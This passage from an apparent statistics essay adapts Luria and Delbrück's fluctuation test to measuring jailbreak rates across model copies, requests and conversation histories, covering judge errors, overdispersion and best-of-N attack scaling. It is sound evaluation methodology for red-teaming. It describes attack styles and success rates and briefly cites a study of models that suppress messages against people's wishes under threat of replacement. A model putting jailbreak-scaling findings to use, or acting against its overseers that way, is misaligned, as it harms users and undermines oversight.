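| Number of ideas | 4.22% | 51.25% | about 10.8% | 33.70% |

For a typical single model, these shares imply a ρ between prompts of about 0.82 for originality and 0.31 for the number of ideas. Neither figure applies to jailbreaks, but the gap between them shows that ρ depends heavily on what the experimenter measures, even in the same responses.

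### Near-duplicate requests

Requests written from one template tend to succeed or fail together. When each unit has its own batch of requests, similar requests within a batch inflate the variance between units. When the requests are themselves the units, near-duplicates make the units alike, which hides variance and leaves fewer independent units than the experimenter thinks.

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for dependence between prompts in 15 test sets. They converted each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculated the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. Every set scored above 0.6, and one set of attacks from the security-testing tool Garak scored 0.88. In four Garak sets they tested,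 treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Attack collections are prone to this because their developers often build new prompts around a weakness they have already found.

An experimenter can run the same check and keep one request from each cluster. But similarity of meaning is only a proxy for dependence, since two requests on different subjects can share the wording that makes them work. Sending every unit the same list of requests, as in the design for trained copies, is safer. The expected variance then falls slightly below the binomial value when some requests work more often than others. If half of the requests work 19% of the time and the other half 1%, the variance is 9% lower than if all of them worked 10% of the time.

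### Reused seeds and cached responses

Two trials with the same prompt and random seed may return the same text, in which case the second adds no information. The same happens when a service caches responses and replays them. These repeats inflate the variance of the count within a unit. If a cache served every response twice, the variance would double while the mean stayed the same.

Repeating the same trials in different groups hides the variance between groups. If an experimenter uses the same seeds, 1 to 100, for every group in a same-history control, all the groups could have identical counts, and the variance would be zero.

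Exact duplicates among the saved responses reveal both problems. Short stock refusals often match by chance, but long responses sampled at ordinary temperatures almost never do.

Prefix caching stores the computation for the opening part of a prompt but still generates a new response each time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows that prefix caching can change the answer to an identical request, even when the server handles only one request at a time. Copies of a conversation history share a long opening, so the experimenter should turn prefix caching off or make sure every trial uses it.

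### Servers and silent model changes

Servers usually process requests from many users in batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the arithmetic for one request can depend on which others share its batch. This is one reason temperature zero does not guarantee identical responses. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each at temperature zero and found exact-match rates of 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

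Batching is unlikely to produce a jackpot by itself. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several processors and batch sizes, and found that the resulting noise hardly affects token probabilities near 0 or 1 but matters between 0.2 and 0.8. This noise could therefore change a response that depends on one evenly balanced token, but it would inflate the variance between units only if whole units ran under different server conditions.

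A change of model is more serious. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may replace the model behind a name without announcing it, and notes that OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" to help users track such changes. Suppose 20 units of 1,000 trials run one after another, and halfway through, an update raises the jailbreak rate from 1% to 3% for every prompt. The mean jailbreak count per unit is then 20 and the variance is about 120, six times the binomial value, even though the units differed only in when they ran.

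Shuffling all 20,000 trials into a random order prevents the excess variance, because each unit then has about half of its trials before the update and half after it. A plot of jailbreaks against time would still show the change.

### Memory between trials

Some chat products link trials by carrying information from one conversation to the next. Repeating a request within one conversation also links trials, and Jordan found that an earlier refusal can make later compliance more or less likely, depending on the model.

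If one success makes the next more likely, a chance success early in a unit can start a long run. The resulting jackpots closely resemble Luria's because later trials inherit something from an earlier one, but the event that caused them happened during the test, after the jailbreak prompt arrived. If a success instead makes the model more cautious, the counts become more even across units, and their variance can fall below the binomial value.

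Each trial should start a new conversation with any memory feature switched off. Within each unit, the experimenter can check for dependence by comparing the jailbreak rate immediately after a jailbreak with the rate immediately after a refusal. The two rates should be about equal if the trials are independent.

### Attackers who adapt or stop early

Many automated attacks revise their prompts after each refusal. Once a revision works, later prompts based on it tend to work too, so the successes cluster. The excess variance then reflects when the attacker's search succeeded and is weak evidence of when the model became susceptible. Such attacks are a reasonable way to find prompts, but the counts should come from new trials with the prompts fixed.

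New trials also guard against the bias that comes from selecting lucky results. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this problem in research on rare misbehaviour. The researchers' first test scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they had to modify them. If someone adjusts a scenario until a model misbehaves and then removes some feature, such as a threat to the model, the misbehaviour rate will probably fall whatever the feature was, because the earlier misbehaviour was partly due to chance. The researchers reduced this risk by trying each modification on randomly chosen versions of the scenario and randomly chosen models.

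Stopping at the first success is a bigger problem because it leaves each unit with a count of 0 or 1. As with one response per prompt, ρ then can't be estimated from the variance. This affects a common version of the attack success rate, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes as the share of requests with at least one success among the permitted attempts.

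Suppose 40 conversation histories each allow up to 100 attempts. If every history has a 1% jailbreak rate per attempt, about 63% of them will have a success. If 63% of the histories have a 100% rate and the rest have a 0% rate, the number of histories with a success will be about the same. Logging the attempt number of each success would recover some of the lost information, since in the second case every success would come on the first attempt.

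The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of attempts for two attacks on one model, a 32-point lead for the first attack became a 50-point lead for the second. In a fluctuation test, every unit should have the same number of trials, and none should stop early.

### Judges whose errors cluster

When jailbreaks are rare, most of the responses that even a good judge labels as jailbreaks can be false positives. Suppose 0.1% of responses are jailbreaks, and a judge catches all of them but also mislabels 1% of the other responses as jailbreaks. Among 100,000 responses, it will flag 100 real jailbreaks and 999 false ones, so about 91% of the flagged responses are false positives.

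The effect on the variance depends on where the errors fall. The table gives four hypothetical cases with 1,000 trials per unit.

| Real jailbreak rate | Rate at which the judge mislabels other responses | Mean count | Variance | Variance ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% in one unit in 40, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 4% in one unit in 40, otherwise 0 | 1% in every unit | 11 | 49 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 1% in every unit | 10 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
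| 0 | 40% in one unit in 40, otherwise 0 | 10 | 3,906 | 391 |

Judge errors partly hide a real jackpot when they are spread evenly. In the last row, the judge's overall error rate is still 1%, but its errors are clustered, which creates a false jackpot.

We have good reason to expect clustering. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three kinds of judge. One attack used prompts in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Its success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% by a language model with written scoring instructions. When they read 50 of the final responses from one model, 31 were just translations of the request back into English.

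The classifier was sometimes stricter than the model judge. For an attack based on fictional scenarios, it found no successes, while the model judge reported a 37.3% success rate. This disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, since they may define success differently, and Nguyen and colleagues had not checked the model judge against human labels. They also chose among multiple responses differently for each judge. Still, gaps this large mean the choice of judge could affect which units look like jackpots.

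A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues studied why jailbreak prompts that succeed once often fail when repeated, using four attacks on five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When they required ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of a single one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from randomness in the judge's verdicts, not from changes in the models' answers. If a judge calls a response harmful 90% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only about 35% of the time.

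For one attack, 86% of prompts passed all ten checks with the judge at temperature zero, and 32% did at temperature one. The paper gives the number of test prompts as ten in one place and 1,000 in another, so the precision of these figures is unclear.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes most of this noise, but the verdicts can still be wrong. If the judge used to mislabel a type of response half the time, it may now mislabel that type every time, which makes the errors cluster more.

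Human labels are the best check on the judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate the judge's bias and correct the results for it. Arawjo also found that close agreement with people does not prevent false findings, and that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". The judge in the 91% example would agree with the truth on 99% of responses.

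When jailbreaks are this rare, a small random sample would probably contain none. In an experiment with 20,000 responses, that judge would flag about 220, of which 20 would be real. A person who doesn't know which unit each response came from could read all 220, plus a random sample of the rest to look for missed jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a statistical framework for assessing a judge's reliability in the same analysis that answers the main research question.

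### Luria's control for a model

To repeat Luria's same-culture control with a model, an experimenter can divide one unit into technical replicates, which are groups of trials that differ only in when and where they run:

1. Choose a unit that produces many jailbreaks, and run 20 new groups of trials on it. Each group should be as large as a unit in the main experiment.
2. Use new seeds throughout, and run the groups on different days and servers.
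3. Mix the responses with those from the main experiment before sending them to the judge.
4. Compare the variance between the groups with the binomial value.

With 20 groups, chance alone usually puts the ratio of observed to binomial variance between about 0.5 and 1.7. A higher ratio means something about the testing conditions affects the counts, and the experimenter should find it before trusting any variance between units. A ratio far below 1 suggests repeated seeds or cached responses.

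The control is sensitive only when the mean count is high. Suppose changes in server conditions make the jailbreak rate vary from group to group with a standard deviation of 30% of its average. The expected variance-to-mean ratio is then about 1 + 0.09 × the mean count. With a mean of one jailbreak per group, the ratio is 1.09, which is too close to 1 to notice. With a mean of 40, it is 4.6. For the same reason, Luria's control with a mean of 51.4 colonies was a stricter check than the one with a mean of 3.3.

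Passing this control doesn't rule out every artefact. All the groups come from one unit, so a judge that consistently misclassifies that unit's responses will make the same mistake in each group. The control also doesn't detect near-duplicate requests. The human labels are needed to find the judge's errors, and the similarity check is needed to find the near-duplicates.

### Modelling the dependence that remains

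Some correlation is unavoidable, and the analysis then has to allow for it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a standard method from the social sciences, clustered standard errors, to the evaluation of language models. If sᵢ is the score on trial i, s̄ the average score and n the number of trials, the formula is

(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

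where the sum covers every ordered pair of different trials in the same cluster. When trials in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of about 3.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now automates these calculations.

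Clustered standard errors give a more accurate margin of error for the average rate, but they only correct for the variance between units, which a fluctuation test has to measure. They also work poorly with few clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the central limit theorem, as Miller's are, become unreliable below a few hundred data points. For estimating the variance between units, a fluctuation test with 20 units has closer to 20 data points than 20,000.

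Hierarchical models are better suited to the task because they estimate several sources of variation at once. For a fluctuation test, a simple one would be

log odds of a jailbreak = overall level + unit effect + request effect + day effect

Each kind of effect has its own standard deviation, and the one for the units is the quantity of interest. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), also from the UK AI Security Institute, provides software for such models. The models use partial pooling, which means that when a group has few trials, data from the other groups also inform its estimate. In one example, AI agents usually passed a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt, and a beta-binomial model, which allows for such overdispersion, fitted better than a binomial one.

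Järviniemi and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to unsafe propensities, using 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 scenarios. In each scenario, the models could act against people's wishes, for example by suppressing a message. The researchers varied 12 features of the scenarios independently and at random. When they pooled the data, they gave each model-scenario pair its own baseline log odds, so that a model with a high rate in one scenario would not distort the estimated effect of a feature. Features that bear on strategy, such as a threat to replace the model, explained about as much of the behaviour as features that do not.

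A fluctuation test could use the same structure, but it would treat the differences between baselines as the result instead of adjusting for them. It would also need to randomize conditions just as carefully. If each unit runs on its own day, no statistical model can separate the effects of unit and day.

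## Measuring overdispersion, and what jailbreak data show

Overdispersion is easy to calculate once an experimenter has accounted for dependence between trials, but it is harder to interpret. Several research groups have published data on how much jailbreak rates vary, and the variation can be as skewed as in Luria's tubes, even when the units have no history in which a trait could have arisen.

### From counts to a dispersion ratio

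Suppose an experiment has K units with M trials each. The calculation has four steps:

1. Count the jailbreaks in each unit. Find the mean count x̄ and the sample variance s², which is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean divided by K − 1.
2. Divide x̄ by M to get the pooled rate p̂, and calculate the binomial variance, Mp̂(1 − p̂).
3. Divide s² by the binomial variance to get the dispersion ratio D. For rare jailbreaks, D is almost the same as variance over mean.
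4. Subtract the sampling noise. The difference s² − Mp̂(1 − p̂), divided by M(M − 1), estimates σ², the variance of the units' true rates.

The ratio also gives an estimate of the intraclass correlation, ρ = (D − 1)/(M − 1).

In an invented example, 40 units each get 1,000 trials. Of these units, 28 have no jailbreaks, 6 have one, 3 have two, and the last 3 have 4, 9 and 15. The mean is 1 and the variance is 7.7, so D is 7.7. Subtracting the noise leaves an estimated standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points in the true rates, around a mean of 0.1%.

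The estimate of ρ is only 0.0067, which looks negligible even though the standard deviation of the rates is 2.6 times their mean. For rare jailbreaks, a more useful form of the relationship is

D ≈ 1 + x̄ × (σ/μ)²

where μ is the mean rate. The spread σ/μ describes the units themselves, while D also depends on how many trials each one had. Ten times as many trials on the same units would raise the expected D from 7.7 to about 68.

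The result may depend heavily on one or two units, so D should also be calculated without them. In the example, D falls to 4.1 without the unit that had 15 jailbreaks, and to 1.75 without the unit that had 9 as well. This isn't a reason to discard those units, since the test is designed to detect jackpots, but a person should read their responses before anyone interprets the ratio.

### How large the ratio has to be

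If every unit has the same rate, (K − 1)D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The table gives the value D must exceed to reject equal rates at the 5% level. The last two columns assume one expected jailbreak per unit.

| Units | D must exceed | Spread σ/μ that gives this D on average | Total trials at a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.88 | 0.94 | 100,000 |
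| 20 | 1.59 | 0.77 | 200,000 |
| 40 | 1.40 | 0.63 | 400,000 |
| 100 | 1.24 | 0.49 | 1,000,000 |

If the true ratio equals the threshold, the test will reject equal rates only about half the time. With 40 units, the true ratio has to be about 1.7 for the test to reject equal rates four times out of five, assuming the rates vary smoothly from unit to unit. If the variation comes from a rare jackpot, the chance of detecting it depends mostly on whether the experiment includes an affected unit.

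The chi-squared approximation fails when jailbreaks are very rare. Suppose 40 units produce only four jailbreaks in total. If the four fall in different units, D is 0.92. If two of them share a unit, D rises to 1.44, which is above the threshold. But four jailbreaks scattered at random over 40 units will include at least two in the same unit 14% of the time, so the nominal 5% test gives a false alarm almost three times as often as it should.

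A parametric bootstrap avoids this problem. The experimenter simulates the experiment perhaps 10,000 times, using the same number of units and trials and the pooled rate in every unit, and calculates D each time. The p-value is the proportion of simulations in which D is at least as large as the observed value. If every unit received the same list of requests, the simulation should give each request its own pooled rate.

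For a fixed total number of trials, many units with a few trials each usually work better than a few units with many. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this trade-off for 10,000 trials and a mean success rate of about 9%. The best allocation was about ten trials per unit for estimating one parameter of the distribution of rates and five for the other. That is roughly a half to one expected success per unit, so one is a reasonable rule of thumb. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, though, this rule requires 10,000 trials per unit.

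Microbiologists have similar advice. Gillet-Markowska, Louvel and Fischer (2015) tested *bz-rates*, their web tool for estimating mutation rates, on simulated experiments with 16 to 384 cultures. Precision improved with the number of cultures and was best when each culture had few mutations, so they recommend not growing the cultures for too long.

### Fitting a distribution to the rates

The dispersion ratio shows that rates differ but not how. Two experiments could both give a D of 8, one because every unit's rate is slightly different and the other because a single unit's rate is very different from the rest. The experimenter can fit a distribution to the counts to tell these cases apart.

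The usual choice is the beta-binomial. It assumes that each unit's rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, here called u and v. The count in each unit is then binomial with that unit's rate. The probability of x jailbreaks in M trials is

P(x) = C(M, x) × B(x + u, M − x + v)/B(u, v)

where C(M, x) is the number of ways to choose x trials out of M, and B is the beta function, a standard function that any statistics package can compute. The mean rate is u/(u + v), and ρ is 1/(u + v + 1). When u is below 1, the curve piles up near zero, so most units have very low rates and a few have much higher ones.

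The fit should use the raw counts. Feng and colleagues point out that fitting a beta distribution to each unit's observed rate treats noisy estimates as exact. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found a similar flaw in an earlier method that sorts observed rates into bins. They simulated 10,000 problems with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The binned method put far too many of these rates near zero, while a beta-binomial fit to the counts recovered the even spread.

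The beta-binomial can also handle units with different numbers of trials, which the simple ratio cannot. Kazdan and colleagues use this to make more attempts on the hardest problems, because they want to predict success after very many attempts. Those extra attempts would add little to a fluctuation test, since its variance comes mostly from the units with the highest rates. Their method assumes fresh, independent attempts, and they explicitly exclude attacks that adapt to earlier responses.

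Some units may never produce a jailbreak. A zero-inflated version of the model gives each unit a probability π of having a rate of exactly zero and otherwise draws its rate from the beta distribution. Feng and colleagues propose this extension for requests that a model always refuses, for example because a filter blocks them. In a fluctuation test, it also describes the pattern that might result if a rare event in training affected only a few copies.

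A large number of zeros is poor evidence for a separate class of unaffected units, because a beta distribution with a small u also predicts many empty units, all with rates slightly above zero. More trials can separate the two explanations. As M increases, the proportion of empty units keeps falling if the rates are merely low, but levels off at π if some units are truly unaffected. The experimenter should again use simulated data to compare the two fits, because π cannot be negative, which makes the standard cut-off for comparing nested models wrong.

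The same likelihood can account for a judge that mislabels a fixed proportion ε of safe responses if each rate p is replaced with ε + (1 − ε)p. Biroli did this for one small model and estimated ε at about 0.3%. But a single ε is not enough, because a check by hand found that false positives made up about 1.4% of all responses to the 20 requests the model resisted best. Almost everything the judge flagged on those requests was a false positive.

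### How much success rates vary between requests

Feng and colleagues used the beta-binomial to describe 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, each tested on 159 harmful requests. Their units are requests, and each trial generates a new prompt, samples a response and judges it. The table shows the six combinations that used the HarmBench classifier as judge. The mean rates and ρ follow from the fitted u and v.

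| Attack | Model | u | v | Mean rate | ρ | p-value for the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from a model trained to attack | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Text from a model trained to attack | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.44 | 0.67 | 68% | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Random changes to letters | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Random changes to letters | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 14.31 | 5% | 0.06 | 0.32 |
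| Rewriting by a reasoning model | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 3.94 | 20% | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Rewriting by a reasoning model | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 5.55 | 10% | 0.14 | below 0.001 |

Across the 12 combinations, ρ ranges from about 0.06 to 0.63. With 100 trials per request, the variance between requests would be roughly 7 to 63 times the binomial value. Anyone who treated requests as Luria's cultures and applied the 1943 rule would conclude that all these jailbreaks existed before the prompt.

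The beta-binomial passed a goodness-of-fit test at the 5% level in nine of the 12 cases. Passing is weak evidence for the exact shape, because many similar curves could also fit data from 159 requests. Of the three failures, one was marginal (p = 0.03) and two were clear (p = 0.007 and p < 0.001). Feng and colleagues attribute the failures partly to an excess of requests with observed rates near 0 or near 1, which suggests two groups of requests instead of one continuous spread. This grouping is not evidence of a rare event in the model's past, however, because all the requests went to the same model.

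### The dispute over the power law

Most of this work was meant to predict how often an attacker succeeds after many attempts. The researchers disagree about the answer because they disagree about the shape of the distribution of success rates near zero.

For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails drops exponentially with the number of attempts. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is about 1 in 37,000 if the success rate is 10%, but about 90% if it is 0.1%. The requests that still haven't succeeded after many attempts are therefore mostly those with the lowest success rates, and their share depends on how common such low rates are. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the fraction of requests with no success after k attempts falls as a power law, proportional to k^(−b), when the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1). The converse also holds under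 mild conditions. This explained why Llama 3 8B, one of the models in their data, did not follow a power law. Every request had succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of nearly unbreakable ones.

A beta distribution has a tail of exactly this form, with b equal to u. Feng and colleagues therefore predict a power law. From 100 attempts per request, they estimated the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method that plugs in each request's observed rate had an error of 12.04 points, mainly because it gives a zero chance of success to any request that has not yet succeeded.

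Halder and colleagues report that a strong enough attack changes the form of the curve. The surviving fraction falls as a power law when the prompt contains no adversarial text. Adding such text to prompts for a small Llama model makes the fraction fall as k^(−ν)e^(−μk), where ν and μ are constants, so the exponential factor eventually dominates. GPT-Turbo-4.5, a stronger model, still followed the power law under attack. In their explanation, the power law occurs only if some requests are almost perfectly safe, and a strong attack on a weak model gives every request at least some minimum chance of an unsafe response.

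Biroli disputes both the power law and the crossover. The main experiment used two Qwen2.5 models and 400 harmful requests. Each request had 100 versions with random noise added, and the model completed each version 300 times. A second run used 10,000 versions with one completion each. In the larger model, the measured exponent rose steadily from 0.33 at 30 versions to 0.89 at 3,000, but it would stay constant under a true power law. Biroli's five-parameter model predicts this kind of drift because its rates are approximately log-normal across requests, and a log-normal distribution has fewer extremely low rates than a beta distribution with a small u.

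Biroli argues that the crossover can come from testing a limited set of requests. Any finite set has one hardest request. After enough attempts, it is nearly the only one left, and its survival falls exponentially. Biroli tested this explanation by repeating the analysis on random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset departed from the predicted curve when its hardest request began to dominate, and this happened later in larger subsets. If all requests shared a real minimum rate, the departure would not shift with subset size in this way.

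The two sides' data conflict less than their conclusions do. Feng and colleagues measure error in percentage points, which hides differences in the tail. In the last row of the table above, they predicted a success rate of 96.4% after 1,000 attempts, and the true figure was 98.7%. The error is only 2.3 points, but the predicted number of surviving requests was 2.7 times the true number. They also note that their method tends to underestimate success, as a fixed exponent would if the true exponent rises. When Biroli fitted both methods to up to 100 versions per request and predicted survival up to 10,000, the beta method was typically wrong by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 and Biroli's by a factor of 1.2. On a second set of 200 requests with stricter judging, the methods did about equally well.

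So the beta-binomial is good enough for moderate extrapolation, and Biroli has the better evidence against a constant exponent, at least for small open models and random noise. Biroli also shows that a finite set of requests can produce an apparent crossover, and that it did so in the Qwen data. The case against Halder and colleagues is weaker because they used constructed adversarial text, which might really give every request a minimum rate. They could check this by repeating the subset analysis on their own data.

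The dispute over the power law matters little to a fluctuation test, because it concerns the units with the lowest rates and the variance comes from those with the highest. Units with rates of one in 10,000 and one in a million will both usually produce no jailbreaks in 300 trials, so an experimenter can estimate D without resolving the dispute.

### Jackpots without inheritance

Biroli's data are especially useful because they include variation within a single request. The 100 noisy versions of a request all ask for the same thing, so they are much more alike than 159 different requests. The model gives the chance that one completion is a jailbreak as

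p = e^(−α − η/T)

Here α is a barrier that belongs to the request, and T is the temperature. The second barrier, η, is different for every noisy version and follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/β. These α and β have nothing to do with the shape parameters of the beta distribution. Averaging over the versions gives

mean of p = e^(−α) × βT/(1 + βT)

mean of p² = e^(−2α) × βT/(2 + βT)

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at T = 1, the average request has α = 2.14 and log β = −2.09, so β is 0.124. Putting these values into the formulas gives:

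| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Highest possible rate, e^(−α) | 11.8% |
| Mean rate | 1.3% |
| Standard deviation of the rates | 2.5 percentage points |
| ρ between noisy versions | 0.05 |
| Mean jailbreaks in 300 completions | 3.9 |
| Variance of the counts | 61 |
| Variance ÷ binomial variance | 16 |

The counts would look much like Luria's. About 61% of the versions would have no jailbreaks in 300 completions, compared with 2% under a binomial distribution with the same mean. The top tenth of the versions would supply 62% of all the jailbreaks. The versions with no jailbreaks would still have rates above zero, so their share would fall to 46% with 3,000 completions each and to 34% with 30,000.

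The factor of 16 depends on the assumed shape of the upper tail. When fitting the data, Biroli replaced the sharp upper limit on p with a beta distribution, because the limit is hard to estimate. With the same central values, the mean rate is still 1.3%, but ρ is about 0.095 and the variance is about 29 times the binomial value rather than 16.

The judge's false positives are a bigger concern. When Biroli checked 500 responses from the smaller Qwen model by hand, only an estimated 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful. A stricter judge was correct on 79% of its flags, and it flagged 0.3% of responses, compared with 4.4% for the main judge. The distributions had the same general form under both judges, but some of the variation in the larger model's counts could come from versions whose responses the judge tends to misclassify.

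The versions differed only because the model responded differently to different noise. Nothing in this experiment grew, and no version inherited anything from another. Biroli took a linear readout of the model's internal state after it had read the noisy request but before it wrote anything, and this readout accounted for about 70% of the variation in the logarithm of the rates between versions of a request. These jackpots therefore came from the text the model received, and they can't be used to infer when the model became capable of the response.

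As a rough guide for the conversation design, if harmless conversation histories changed the jailbreak rate as much as this noise does (ρ = 0.05), an experiment with 100 copies per history would have a dispersion ratio of about 6. With 40 histories, a test would easily reject equal rates because of this variation alone.

### Why the shape does not settle it

A trait that spreads by inheritance may leave a more specific signature than high variance. Microbiologists use the full shape of the distribution. The *bz-rates* tool fits the curve that Luria and Delbrück's growth model predicts and warns the user if the counts do not match. Gillet-Markowska and colleagues tested it on 30 yeast cultures with a mutation that slows growth. From the counts alone, the tool estimated that mutants grew at 0.82 times the normal rate, with an interval of 0.68 to 1.05, and direct measurement gave 0.76. For 42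 cultures from the 1943 experiment, it estimated a relative growth rate of 1.02, which supports the usual assumption that resistant cells grew as fast as the others.

These estimates are meaningful because we already know that yeast and bacteria divide. A good fit alone would not show that growth had occurred. Any set of counts with jackpots could also arise without inheritance if each unit had a fixed rate equal to its count divided by M. Repeating the experiment with those rates would reproduce the large counts almost exactly. Most designs with a language model have no predicted curve to compare with the data. The exception is the design that copies a conversation after every turn, where a change at a known turn would affect a known fraction of the copies.

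A recent result from statistical physics supports the same point more generally. In *Alternative routes to universal diversity scaling in component systems*, Mazzolini, Agasso and colleagues (2026) studied collections of things built from reusable parts, including 3,034 books, 7,137 LEGO sets and the proteins of 8,337 bacteria. They counted the distinct parts in each item, such as the different words in a book. In each collection, the variance of this count rose roughly as the square of its mean, far faster than it would under independent sampling.

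They then compared two explanations. In the first, each item grows one part at a time, and an item that already has more kinds of parts is more likely to gain a new kind. Growth models produced the observed pattern only if that chance was proportional to the current diversity divided by the current size. In the second explanation, items simply belong to different hidden types, such as topics, and each type has its own typical diversity. The pattern then follows from basic probability, because the variance is approximately

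mean + (spread between types)² × mean²

When the mean is large, the second term dominates, whatever process built the items. This relationship is the formula for D above multiplied by the mean count.

Hidden types also made diversity appear to generate more diversity, which had seemed to be a sign of growth. Mazzolini and colleagues conclude that the two explanations are "phenomenologically indistinguishable" when judged by the average trend, the size of the fluctuations and the apparent rate at which new parts appear. Their data concern vocabularies and parts lists, not jailbreaks, but the argument about variance does not depend on what is counted.

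The 1943 formulas behave in much the same way. If cultures grow until the expected number of mutations in the whole experiment rises from 100 to 1,000, the likely variance increases by a factor of 100 and the likely mean by a factor of 15. The variance therefore grows slightly more slowly than the square of the mean, but the difference would be hard to detect in a few dozen units with jackpots.

Mazzolini and colleagues made progress by using information from outside the counts, such as the theme printed on a LEGO set or the known family of a bacterium. A fluctuation test on a language model similarly needs either a record of which units share a history or a design that removes other differences that could explain the variation. Giving every trained copy the same prompts removes the source of the variation in Biroli's experiment, but a high ratio between copies may still reflect a general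 weakening of refusals, as in Fraser and colleagues' results, rather than the particular jailbreak under study.

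## Reading the result when origins are mixed

Once the experimenter has excluded artefacts, a high dispersion ratio shows that the jailbreak prompt did not simply act the same way on every unit, but it does not show that all the jailbreaks were latent. For example, suppose 40 trained copies of a model get 1,000 trials each. The prompt induces a jailbreak in 0.1% of trials on every copy, and each copy also has a one-in-40 chance of having acquired an extra 4% jailbreak rate in training. Each source contributes one jailbreak per copy on average. The variance in jailbreaks per copy is about 41 and the dispersion ratio is about 20, so a test would easily reject equal rates even though half the jailbreaks are prompt-induced.

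The induced half of the jailbreaks is hard to see in the variance-to-mean ratio because a rare event with the same probability in every copy adds equally to the mean and the variance. Here, the induced jailbreaks add one to each, while the few copies with latent jailbreaks add about 40 to the variance.

The fraction of copies with no jailbreaks is more informative about the induced share. If a shared source produces an average of λ jailbreaks per copy, at most a fraction e^(−λ) of the copies should have none, so λ can be at most about −ln(fraction of copies with none). In this example, about 14 of the 40 copies would have none, so λ is at most 1.05 of the mean of 2 jailbreaks per copy. The bound covers anything that all copies share, including a trait inherited from a common ancestor.

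The same calculation gives a much tighter limit for Luria's experiment 23. Because 29 of the 87 cultures had no resistant cells, the virus can have induced at most about 1.1 resistant cells per culture, or 4% of the mean of 28.6. This assumes that every culture had the same chance of induction, and it ignores sampling error.

### The model that nobody tested in 1943

*Luria-Delbrück, revisited* (Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues, 2017) fitted three models to the original counts: one in which all resistance came from mutations during growth, one in which the virus induced all of it, and one that combined the two, with a separate rate for each. It used only experiments 22 and 23, because most of the others had about ten cultures each and could hardly distinguish the models.

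The exact formulas were too slow to compute, so the study used simulation. Each simulated culture started with about 135 cells and doubled 21 times. The study ran 30 million cultures for each of 1,681 pairs of rates and compared the results with Luria's counts.

A combined model always fits at least as well as either simple model, because setting one of its rates to zero reduces it to one of them. Bayesian model selection corrects for this by averaging each model's fit over all the rates that seemed plausible beforehand. An extra rate therefore counts against a model if most of its plausible values fit badly.

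The virus-only model fit experiment 22 very poorly. The best fit had a spontaneous rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ per cell and an induced rate of 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a culture of about 280 million cells, these rates give roughly one spontaneous mutation and 0.11 induced ones. Since spontaneous mutants multiply before the virus arrives, only about 1% of the resistant cells would be induced.

After the correction for complexity, the odds favoured the purely spontaneous model over the combined one by only 2.8 to 1, or 2.0 to 1 under a different assumption about plausible rates. If the three models start out equally likely, the combined model still has a probability of 26% under the first assumption and 33% under the second.

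For experiment 23, the best-fitting model had no induced resistance, but it still fit poorly because the real data had too many very high counts. Holmes and colleagues generated 100,000 artificial data sets from this model and estimated that the probability of getting one as unlikely as Luria's was below 10⁻⁴. They suspect contamination or some further process, and conclude that experiment 23 cannot be used to choose between the hypotheses. That conclusion seems too strong for the virus-only model, which cannot produce a mean of 28.6 while leaving a third of the cultures with no resistant bacteria, but it is fair for the comparison between the other two models.

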